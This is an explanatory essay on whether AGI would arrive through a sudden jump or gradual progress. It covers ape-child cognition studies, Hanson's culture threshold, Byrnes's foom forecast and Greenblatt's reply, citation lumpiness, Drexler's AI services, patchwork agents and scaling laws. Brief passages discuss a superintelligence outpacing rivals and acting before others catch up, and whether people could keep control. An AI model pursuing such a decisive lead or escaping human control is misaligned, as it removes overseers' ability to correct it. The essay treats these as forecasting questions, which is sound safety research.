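Comparing humans with other apes might reveal what our species added. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not yet started school. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing amounts. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning from a demonstration.

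Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains. The researchers reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children would lead by a similar margin in both areas, but they did not.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
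| Pointing to ask for a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Copying a demonstrated solution was tested in only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. In the physical tasks, the children's poor result with the stick hides their lead in the other three tests of cause and effect, where they averaged 80% to the chimpanzees' 63%.

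Herrmann and colleagues recognise that this could also mean that humans have a special ability to understand hidden causes, such as the reward inside a rattling cup or another person's intentions. This ability would be broader than social skill, and would be the closest thing in these results to a new core.

The children's age is a bigger obstacle to ruling out a general advantage. A better general learner might not know more at two and a half than chimpanzees that were ten on average. Its advantage might appear mainly in how much it learned over the next twenty years. By adulthood, humans are far ahead on physical problems too. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this to culture, which children absorb through their early social skills, but a slowly developing general ability would produce the same result.

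The study's strongest evidence is against the idea that human toddlers are already better than apes at everything. This weakens the simplest version of the "more of the same brain" account, in which a larger brain improves every ability at once. Fossils raise a similar difficulty. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, had a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's but left few signs of elaborate cultural differences between groups.

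The idea that humans learn better from others fits the scores best, and the very large gap in copying supports it directly. But social skill alone can't be enough to produce technology, because dogs have none even though they do better than chimpanzees on social tasks like these. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks.

If the ferret experiments show that the cortex runs a general learning procedure, then ferrets have that procedure too, and it cannot be a new core that appeared in humans. It could still be the core of human intelligence, and the differences between species could come from how much cortex an animal has and what it learns from.

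### Culture as a threshold

Hanson attributes human success to culture, and thinks a small change in the brain was enough to start it. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he argues that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and that language, free hands and a wider range gave humans that support. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he suggests that early culture depended on being able to watch what someone else was doing, relate it to one's own body and control one's hands well enough to repeat it. He thinks chimpanzees fall slightly short on each of these, and that modest improvements could have taken humans past the threshold for culture.

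A simple model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose a population passes on a share *p* of its skills to the next generation. Each existing skill also leads to *b* new ones, and each generation works out one more from scratch:

next stock of skills = (*p* + *b*) × current stock + 1

If *p* is 0.90 and *b* is 0.05, the stock levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 20 skills. If copying improves slightly, raising *p* to 0.97, the stock keeps growing by about 2% a generation. Starting from 20 skills, it reaches about 1.4 million after 500 generations. Real populations would run into other limits, but the example shows that a huge difference in results doesn't require a huge difference in brains.

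The strongest reply to Hanson is that chimpanzees have access to human culture now but can't make much use of it. If accumulated knowledge were the main thing they lacked, a chimpanzee raised among people should learn a good deal of it. Hanson had earlier answered Yudkowsky that most animals refuse to take orders. That may explain why chimpanzees don't work in factories, but it doesn't explain why patient teachers have failed to give one an ordinary education. In the 2019 interview, Hanson conceded that chimpanzees are hard to teach, despite some remarkable successes, and that they probably lack something culture requires.

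What apes lack matters more than the later build-up of human culture. Watching and copying would be enough to learn many ways of making a stone tool, but not to learn algebra, because a student who only copies the teacher's pen strokes will fail on the next problem. Children must also be able to understand why a method works and apply it to something new, and somebody had to invent the method. Heyes would say that culture builds part of this ability too, but the brain must still be capable of acquiring it.

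Hanson's account therefore explains how a small biological change could have had enormous effects, but it doesn't show that the change improved only the ability to copy. It could equally have improved general learning, which then made culture useful. Hanson told AI Impacts that a major difference in architecture between human and other primate brains would change his mind. From what he had read, researchers had mostly found the same parts with different emphasis. That is evidence against a new core in humans, but we would see the same pattern if humans had inherited a general learner from earlier mammals.

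## Whether a single core implies a sudden jump

Even if intelligence has a simple general core, such as a learning procedure that humans share with other mammals, AI capability would not necessarily jump when somebody worked out how to build it. The size of any jump would also depend on what AI could already do, how well unfinished versions of the core worked and how much computing power they needed.

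### A jump to AGI or from AGI

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses that forecasters often treat as one. "Sudden emergence" means that AI has little effect on the world until a system with roughly human abilities appears quite abruptly. An "explosive aftermath" means that such a system, however it arrived, soon becomes far more capable than any person. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes it as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI", and notes that people who talk of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which of the two they mean.

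In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel calls the usual picture of sudden emergence the "brain in a box". In this picture, the world goes from having AI that does a few narrow jobs to having one system that thinks about as well as a person in most respects, within perhaps a day or a month. He says that classic warnings about AI often assume this and argue in detail only about what happens next.

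His alternative is a "smooth expansion", in which AI takes on more tasks each year and individual systems become gradually more general. The first system that can do everything a person can might then be far better than people at most of it. Other very capable systems would already exist, and their smaller failures would have given people some warning.

Either jump could happen without the other. AI might spread gradually through the economy and then improve explosively once it could do AI research unaided. Or a team might discover a brain in a box and then find that every further gain took ten times as much computing power. A simple core is mainly a reason to expect sudden emergence, because finding it would bring AI to the human level. It supports an explosive aftermath only if improving the core also takes few resources.

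### The "one algorithm" argument

AI Impacts calls the argument from a simple core to a sudden jump "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people might find it in a few steps, perhaps one. If it is also very valuable, each step should bring a huge gain. The survey lists some reasons to think intelligence is like this. Evolution found it fairly quickly, and the mental moves that Go requires may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI, may already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

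Believing in a single simple algorithm for intelligence is compatible with expecting either a sudden jump or smooth progress. Finding the algorithm might cause a jump if nobody has it yet. But if deep learning is that algorithm and we still lack AGI, the remaining work is probably building enough hardware to run it, which people have usually expected to go smoothly.

Some people expect a jump from hardware too, because a modest increase in brain size seems to have made humans far more capable than other apes. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped that much, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they reached any given level of ability.

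The main objection to the argument is that large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps.

People disagree about how rare jumps are. AI Impacts' later investigation found more of them than this survey assumed. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one participant reports looking at about 50 technologies and finding big discontinuities much more often than the 5% others had mentioned. That count was informal, and one of its examples, the printing press, is marked as probably wrong. The argument also needs a rate for simple inventions in particular, and neither count provides one.

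### Five more premises

Even if intelligence has a simple core, a forecaster needs at least five more premises to conclude that a jump will put one project far ahead, and each of them could be false.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody is using the core yet | The remaining work is mostly hardware, data and refinement, so progress may be smooth |
| Partial versions are nearly useless | Capability rises in several steps as the versions improve |
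| Computing power is not the limit | Capability rises only as fast as developers can add computing power |
| No rival method performs almost as well | The core brings a small gain over what people already use |
| Others cannot copy it quickly | Capability may still jump, but no single project stays ahead |

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes the premise about partial versions. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one. That version would already transform the world, leaving less for the final step to change.

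The history of steam engines supports him. The earliest ones wasted most of their fuel and could only pump water, and they needed many improvements before they could move their own weight. The steam-engine example from the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* is different because it involves copying a finished machine, and the copy may not run until the last part is in place. So a jump is more likely if researchers reverse-engineer the brain than if they gradually improve crude designs of their own.

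A lack of computing power could hold back even a very good algorithm. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale tests of key innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. One reason for the gap is that some innovations help more as training runs get bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says this is true of many past improvements to language models.

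Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes the same point about DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model. Its final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's most helpful innovations work best at large scale.

If the core behaved like this, a small team could discover it and see nothing remarkable. A company with large data centres might then try the same idea and get a much bigger jump, because it could supply all the computing power at once. However, an algorithm as efficient as the brain might not need a data centre. One participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a brain does very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which cost about $200,000 in 2025.

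The evidence on copying concerns how much less it costs later models to match earlier ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, examines models from 2023 to 2025. It finds that the computing power needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year, compared with about 3 in an earlier study. Matching a $100 million training run a year later would cost about $6 million if the factor were 16, and $33 million if it were 3.

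A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of this result. Their developers seem to have made up for weaker algorithms with a lot of computing power, so later models could easily match the two. The critic expects a figure close to the earlier one if both are excluded.

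Even the lower rate would let well-funded rivals who knew roughly what to do catch up within a year or two. That is quick enough if AI keeps improving at its usual pace, but far too slow if the leading system goes from unimpressive to superhuman in two weeks. The premise about copying therefore depends partly on how fast the jump is.

### The same algorithm at 10% and at 90%

The size of a jump depends heavily on how good the rival methods are. Suppose that existing AI systems score 10% on a test of office work, and that scores have been rising by 5 percentage points a year. Somebody then discovers an algorithm that scores 95%. In years of earlier progress, the discontinuity is:

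(95 − 10) ÷ 5 = 17 years

Now suppose that nobody discovers the algorithm for another 16 years. By then the old methods have reached 90%, and the discontinuity is:

(95 − 90) ÷ 5 = 1 year

The algorithm is equally simple and general in both cases. Each year that the old methods keep improving reduces the jump by one year of progress.

The choice of measure still matters. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of its jobs (0.9^20), while one that does so 95% of the time will finish 36% (0.95^20). The late discovery adds only 5 points to the test score but triples the number of finished jobs.

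AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to the ease of copying software, arguing that copying amplifies a jump if the new software is already far better than what people have, but does not otherwise create one. A team that has built one AGI could soon run a huge number of them, and this would cause a jump in the world's total intelligence only if the AGI were far better than what it replaced. A new audio player can also be copied in huge numbers, but little changes when it appears because each copy replaces a player that is only slightly worse.

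AI Impacts argues that this comparison applies even to AGI, although it would be the first of its kind. It calls the opposing idea "starting high" and illustrates it with the first aeroplane, which was already 40 feet wide. Nobody had to begin with planes the width of an atom. AI Impacts replies that when a new ability matters, people have usually already been improving some broader measure, such as how well they turn resources into profit. On that measure, the first AGI would have to compete with existing AI and the people who use it.

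### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the most developed recent argument that nearly all of these premises hold. He believes that large language models lack the core and will never reach superintelligence, however much developers enlarge or refine them. As an example, he says that no existing AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people do this, so he argues that some algorithm must be able to.

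He calls the cortex an existence proof in this sense. It proves that such an algorithm is possible, and Byrnes adds that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome. But the cortex is much weaker evidence about how simple the algorithm is, or how well a partial copy would work.

One objection is that somebody would probably have found such a valuable core by now. Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, long after they became possible, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that has gone unsolved despite a $1 million prize, and says that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. He doesn't expect language models to find the new paradigm by themselves, because he thinks they will remain ordinary research tools, much like search engines.

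He expects the new kind of AI to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into training language models in 2022. Training might take a couple of weeks.

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive brain-like AI and superintelligence depends on a contrast with language models. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human text, but he thinks human knowledge also limits what they can do. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games, so most of the research would go into making it useful at all. Once it could reach human understanding, Byrnes thinks it could go further with more training and little new research, since engineers could make it larger and faster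 and run many copies.

He also can't think of an obstacle that would make the rise gradual. It would have to let the AI do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of effort. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for help in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, Byrnes's does not depend on AI improving itself. He thinks that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be excellent at nearly everything else, so the most important change would already have happened. In Garfinkel's terms, he predicts a sudden emergence, which might carry the system past the human level in the same training run.

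Byrnes relies least on the premise about copying. He expects that once people understand the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to use it. One group could keep its lead only if it kept the method secret or its AI acted before anyone else caught up.

### Weak versions and blended methods

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply. He agrees that language models may not lead all the way to superintelligence, but expects weak versions of any new method to come first. Developers would run these early versions on large computer clusters and combine them with language models, so the new method would become part of the existing trend. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

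He also proposes an obstacle of the kind Byrnes could not find. The first useful version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and researchers could take a long time to close that gap. Language models, for example, took years to refine even though the basic idea is simple.

Greenblatt draws a different lesson from board games as well. Programs took many years to pass from weak to superhuman play at chess and Go. From the AlphaGo Zero results, he estimates that ten times as much computing power raises a program's strength by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players differ. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the middle of the field, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. If each tenfold increase adds 3, the program needs:

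(7.5 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.8 tenfold increases, or about 70 times as much computing power

His own range is 30 to 300 times. A company that started small could manage that quickly, but one that was already using its largest data centre would have to wait.

Another participant argued that evolution can keep a change only if it helps immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. But the participant conceded that one of them could still account for most of the value.

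Byrnes answered that the early versions may help an animal without impressing an AI company. A system that lacks one essential part might do only what language models can already do, then pass them and reach superintelligence soon after that part is added.

He also doubts that blending would help. He thinks a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said in a given situation would get in the way of her understanding. She learns more by noticing that she is confused and asking a question. Greenblatt replied that developers only need some way to benefit from human data, and that language models already gain broad skills from reading computer code. Greenblatt's position seems stronger, because developers have a large incentive to find such a method and would not have to imitate Alice's brain exactly.

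Byrnes's answer also creates a problem for his forecast. He counts the remaining research from the point when the new AI does impressive things that language models can't. As language models improve, that standard rises, so the new AI has to be closer to superintelligence before the count begins. The remaining research then looks shorter, but the improvement over existing AI is smaller too, as in the example where the old methods had reached 90%. His forecast of a large jump therefore relies heavily on his belief that language models will stay poor at some important kinds of work.

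Greenblatt gave around a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than about 32 leading AI chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. But he gave a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one happening before very powerful superintelligence. He thought people in AI safety tended to underrate the possibility of such a jump.

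### Byrnes's 2026 update

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that since 2018, changes to the core learning algorithm of language models, apart from the transformer, have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold. If so, researchers got most of the way to the limit of their approach fairly early. He considers this weak evidence for a sudden jump, because a new paradigm might also approach its limit soon after people start using it. He adds that he is not an expert on training language models.

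The estimate leaves out much of what made language models useful, including better training data, the ability to handle long documents, training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning. Byrnes counts these separately and agrees that they matter. An algorithm can be close to its maximum efficiency and still need years of development before it can do a job. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to skip much of that work because it would learn for itself, which is the point in dispute.

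In an interview in early 2026, he said that language models had probably become more powerful than he would have guessed. He had also stopped predicting that they would "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He still thought they could not spend years building new ideas on top of other new ideas, as humans did when they invented mathematics.

### How new a "new paradigm" has to be

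Many sceptics agree with Byrnes that AGI will need a new paradigm, but conclude that AGI must be far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, replies that some new paradigms are a bigger change than others. Alexander compares AI methods to species and asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and language models will be. Both will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun, for example, expects AGI to keep deep learning but abandon language models.

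To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. His figures match a simple formula, in which *T* is the number of years since the last advance of a given size and *t* is the number of years ahead:

chance of another within *t* years = *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. Modern deep learning was about sixteen years old, which gives roughly a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within five years. The need for a new paradigm is therefore a poor reason to assume that AGI is decades away.

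The rule is very rough, because it uses only the time since the last advance. The next advance as big as the transformer might not be the one that AGI needs, or AGI might need several. Alexander acknowledges that discoveries may get harder, but expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to compensate.

An early arrival need not be sudden. Alexander thinks companies will not risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. He expects progress to then continue from where language models left off, at about the same rate.

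Another part of his essay makes the same rate less certain. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. Companies have now built the data centres, so they could quickly use a promising new method to train models the size of a human brain. The slow scaling that gave people time to get used to language models might not happen again. If Byrnes is right about how little computing power the core needs, enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs would already exist when somebody discovers the core.

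## Whether many specialised parts imply gradual progress

The many-tools forecast needs extra premises too. Its simplest version treats an AI's ability as the sum of *n* parts that are about equally valuable and work independently. Each new part then adds about 1/*n* of the total, or 0.1% in a system of 1,000 parts. If builders finish 50 parts a year, the project takes 20 years and each part is worth about a week of progress. Random timing has little effect on this pace, since builders would still finish between 43 and 57 parts in about two years out of three.

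Having many small steps also makes the end of the project easier to predict. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson considered an invention that arrives all at once after an average wait of 200 years. It would have a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, with no warning. If progress were less lumpy, he said, the wait might be 10% longer or shorter, but the invention would take roughly that long. His figures fit a project of 100 independent steps that take 2 years each on average, with each discovery equally likely at any moment. The standard deviation of the total wait is then:

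2 × √100 = 20 years

This reasoning can fail if a few parts are far more valuable than the rest, or if the parts are worth little until all of them are in place.

### Parts of very unequal size

Some quantities have a heavy tail, which means that extremely large values are rare but still common enough to matter. Wealth is an example, since one billionaire can own more than a whole town. In the simplest case, the chance that a part is more than *x* times the size of the smallest one is *x*^(−*a*). The tail exponent, *a*, determines how quickly large parts become rare. When *a* is above 1, the largest of *n* parts is typically about *n*^(1/*a*) times the smallest, and the average part is *a* ÷ (*a* − 1) times the smallest. The largest part's share of the total is therefore roughly:

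*n*^(1/*a*) ÷ (*n* × *a*/(*a* − 1))

| Tail exponent | Share of the largest of 1,000 parts | Share of the largest of 1 million parts |
|---|---|---|
| No tail (equal parts) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | Half or more, on average | Half or more, on average |

The formula doesn't apply to the last row. With an exponent below 1, adding parts no longer makes the largest one unimportant, because a bigger collection is likely to include an even bigger part.

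In the 20-year project, a part worth 3.3% of the total would cause a discontinuity of about eight months. A ten-year discontinuity would require a part worth half the total. A moderately heavy tail therefore makes progress uneven without making a very large jump likely.

### Hanson's evidence on lumpiness

Hanson calls progress lumpy when a few large advances account for much of it. He thinks AI progress is about as lumpy as other kinds of innovation, and so not very lumpy. In the interview, he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump but said it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing. He also said that if you track the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, the biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total improvement. He added that the gains from big insights are also spread out, because big insights depend on many small ones.

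Christiano made a similar point in a written discussion with Yudkowsky. He argued that the more people have searched an area, the more confident we can be that doing much better will take many separate ideas. He thought this was especially true of big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

Hanson's most concrete evidence comes from citation counts. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) studied 14 fields, from mathematics to tropical medicine. Some fields cite far more than others, so the study divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year. The results followed nearly the same curve in every field, and that curve was approximately lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the citation counts roughly formed a bell curve.

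Their data include 20 sets of articles, each from one field and one year. The most cited article in each set received between 0.4% and 4.6% of the set's citations, with a median of about 0.8%. If citations measured progress, the median top article would be worth about three days of its field's work. However, sets that each cover a single year could easily miss the kind of advance that comes once in several decades.

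Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked the finding in 184 fields. They calculated how many citations, relative to the field's average, an article needed to be in the top 10% overall. If every field had the same curve, about 10% of each field's articles would reach that level. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in materials research on paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The match was better without uncited articles. Hanson's claim that lumpiness is the same in every field is therefore too strong, although many fields look similar.

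Issawiki's *Lumpiness* raises a different objection, that foom might not need AI to be unusually lumpy. In every field, a few papers already get far more citations than the rest, and one advance of that kind might be enough. The shares above suggest that the best paper of an ordinary year would not be enough, but they don't show how large the best advance of a century would be.

### What citations measure

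Citations are a poor measure of the size of an advance. Traag (2022) stresses in *Citation models and research evaluation* that nobody can observe the quality of research directly. Researchers may stop citing a result once everyone knows it, as has happened with the Nash equilibrium in game theory. They may also cite a paper because others already have, which could turn a small early lead into a very large one. Traag warns that this effect is hard to prove, since a better paper would also keep collecting more citations.

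The way citations spread could also hide differences between fields. Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, followed physics, mathematics and economics papers from 1984. In his model, authors find some papers directly and others in the reference lists of papers they already cite. He found that the initial appeal of papers varied in much the same way in all three fields, but the spread through reference lists differed. After rescaling, the curves for the three fields matched in the early years but not later. Within physics, the later mismatch was greatest among the most cited papers, where a giant advance should appear.

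A shared citation habit could even produce the same curve in every field. If researchers always gave the most citations to the year's best result, however far ahead of the others it was, a field with one enormous advance would look just like a field with none. Hanson thinks this would be surprising, but citation counts alone can't rule it out.

Citations therefore give only weak support to the forecast of gradual progress. Citation counts also measure each advance separately, so they would not show that a minor paper had supplied the last piece needed to make many earlier advances useful.

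### Parts that need one another

Suppose a system has ten parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its output is all ten qualities multiplied together. Nine parts are perfect and the last is at 0.1:

1.0^9 × 0.1 = 0.1

Fixing the last part raises the output from 0.1 to 1.0, a tenfold gain. If the qualities added up instead, the output would rise from 9.1 to 10, a gain of only about 10%. Issawiki compares the first case to "adding a missing gear". The finished system can improve suddenly even if no single discovery is large.

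Whether this is a discontinuity depends on what happened before. If all ten parts began at 0.1 and builders fixed one a year, the output would grow tenfold every year. The last year would add 90% of the final output but would still follow the exponential trend exactly. If the other nine parts had been perfect for decades and the output had hardly moved, the last fix would be a very large discontinuity. If the last part improved slowly, so would the output. Complementarity therefore produces a jump mainly when the last part improves abruptly, or when the system is useless below some threshold.

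AI Impacts gives a reason why such thresholds may matter less than they seem to. If guns suddenly became a hundred times more useful once their bullets reached 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to build one. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so its value for money might barely change. AI Impacts suggests that this happened with nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power for a given weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

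People can also supply a part that a machine lacks. In the ten-part example, someone who does the last job at a quality of 0.8 raises the output to 0.8. If a machine later does that job perfectly, output rises by only 25%. For example, AI Impacts notes that drivers already let computers navigate for them, so self-driving cars will not bring a jump in navigation.

Not every AI ability can be combined with human ones. A computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough in all conditions, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when the cars become common. People are also slower and more expensive than software. Even if their help keeps the quality of the work from jumping, the amount of work could jump once AI can do it without them.

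### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) explains how a collection of specialised systems could become general. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, where a service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. He compares the range of possible tasks to a space that services cover like tiles. The system sends each request to the service that covers it. If the request falls into a gap, a slower and more expensive service trains a new tool for the job. If that isn't enough, AI research services can look for new methods.

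General ability therefore comes from being able to develop new services, so no single agent has to be able to do everything or to rewrite itself. Drexler's slides for a workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), state that "Automated service development is general intelligence".

Drexler thinks gradual automation could still lead to explosively fast progress. If AI can gradually automate every human task, he reasons, it can gradually automate every task in AI research, and each improvement will help with the next. He thinks people could keep control, partly because basic research needs little human guidance and people would give much more guidance to the applications that affect the world.

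Gradual automation can end in a sharp acceleration. Suppose that developing a new service takes ten tasks of equal length, and that automating a task makes it almost instant. Automating five tasks doubles the speed, and automating nine makes development ten times as fast. Automating the tenth removes the remaining human delay. If that last task were inventing new methods, and it could not be automated until a late breakthrough, the collection of services could start to expand abruptly. The improvement would be spread across many systems, so this would not be foom in the strict sense.

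Hanson discusses the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and distinguishes two kinds of lumpiness. His own argument is about the size of innovations, while Drexler's is about whether one system must do a large bundle of tasks because dividing the work would be inefficient. Hanson compares AI services to firms, which he says gain from doing a job themselves mainly when it needs close coordination with their other work or is hard to put in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which he contrasts with Marx and Engels's expectation that capitalism would produce a few giant monopolies.

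Critics whom Hanson quotes expected single systems to handle larger bundles of tasks. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought specialised services would come first, but expected a single general agent to then beat them at most tasks. He had seen deep learning do better when one system learned a whole job than when engineers divided it into pieces. Another critic argued that if many services needed similar abilities, combining those services would be more efficient. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that much larger ones would need more.

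The evidence from language models has mostly supported the critics. Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single general technology now translates, summarises and writes code. Developers still adapt these models to particular jobs and connect them to other tools, as his account would suggest. Even with a single general system, the ability to do many tasks need not arrive suddenly, since the system can improve a little with each version.

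### A patchwork of agents

In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents. Each agent would fall short of AGI, but together they could do the full range of human tasks. In one example, an agent in charge of a financial report asks a second agent to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone. The researchers expect companies to build such groups partly because a cheap specialist is often good enough, while the best general model costs too much for most jobs.

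Individual skills might exist long before a group of agents can use them, because the agents need ways to find one another and exchange work. To let any two of 100 agents work together, engineers could need up to 4,950 connections (100 × 99 ÷ 2). With a shared standard, they need only 100, one for each agent. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

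They consider both a gradual and a sudden arrival. Skills might accumulate slowly, or a smarter orchestrator, a system that divides up jobs and assigns them to agents, could make better use of all the existing agents at once. If connecting agents to a business became almost effortless, companies might also adopt them much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Electricity, for example, required so much reorganisation that measured productivity could fall before it rose.

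How much a new orchestrator would add depends on how well the agents already work together. In the financial example, an analyst could carry each result from one agent to the next, so the orchestrator would mainly save the analyst's time. It would help much more with jobs that have thousands of steps and that no person could coordinate quickly enough. Earlier orchestrators would probably have provided some of that gain, though, so a large jump would require the new one to be far better.

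People might not recognise a patchwork AGI immediately, because tests of individual agents would not reveal what the group could do. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations produce new abilities, and which groups form stable, heavily used connections. Since general ability might emerge continuously, they recommend monitoring how fast these measures rise as well as whether they pass a threshold.

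## How much of recent AI progress came from a few insights

Nearly all leading AI systems since about 2020 have used one design, the transformer. One account is that researchers found a single powerful design and then mostly built larger versions of it. Another is that the transformer was one improvement among many, and that most of the gains came from better data, better training and a lot of engineering. Several research groups have tried to measure how much each of these factors contributed.

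### What the transformer changed

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The best earlier models mostly used a design called long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Details from early in the text can fade from the summary, and training is slow because each step has to wait for the one before.

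Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the running summary in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In their design, the network scores how relevant each of the other tokens is to the one it is working on, then takes a weighted average of the information they carry. The weight on token *j* is:

weight_j = e^(score_j) ÷ Σ e^(score)

For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens give weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network can learn to put most of the weight for "it" on "trophy", however many words lie between them. The network can also do these calculations for every token of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The first results looked useful but not revolutionary, with the transformer beating the best earlier systems by about 2 points on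 a 100-point scale in a standard test of English-to-German translation.

The same design works for images because attention works the same way whatever a token stands for. A developer can cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 small squares and turn each into a list of numbers, just as a language model does with a word. Earlier image networks were built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most to each other. A transformer has to learn such patterns, like most of its content, from training examples, so it often needs more data, but the same architecture can learn from prose, computer code or photographs.

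### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A common form of the law is:

L = E + k × C^(−b)

*L* is the loss and *C* is the computation used in training. *E* is the error that would remain however long training went on, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants *k* and *b* depend on the design and the data.

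Gundlach and colleagues measured *b* at 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times as much. They put the exponent from a larger study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), at 0.154. At that value, halving the error would take only about 90 times as much computation, so a small change in the exponent greatly changes the computation needed.

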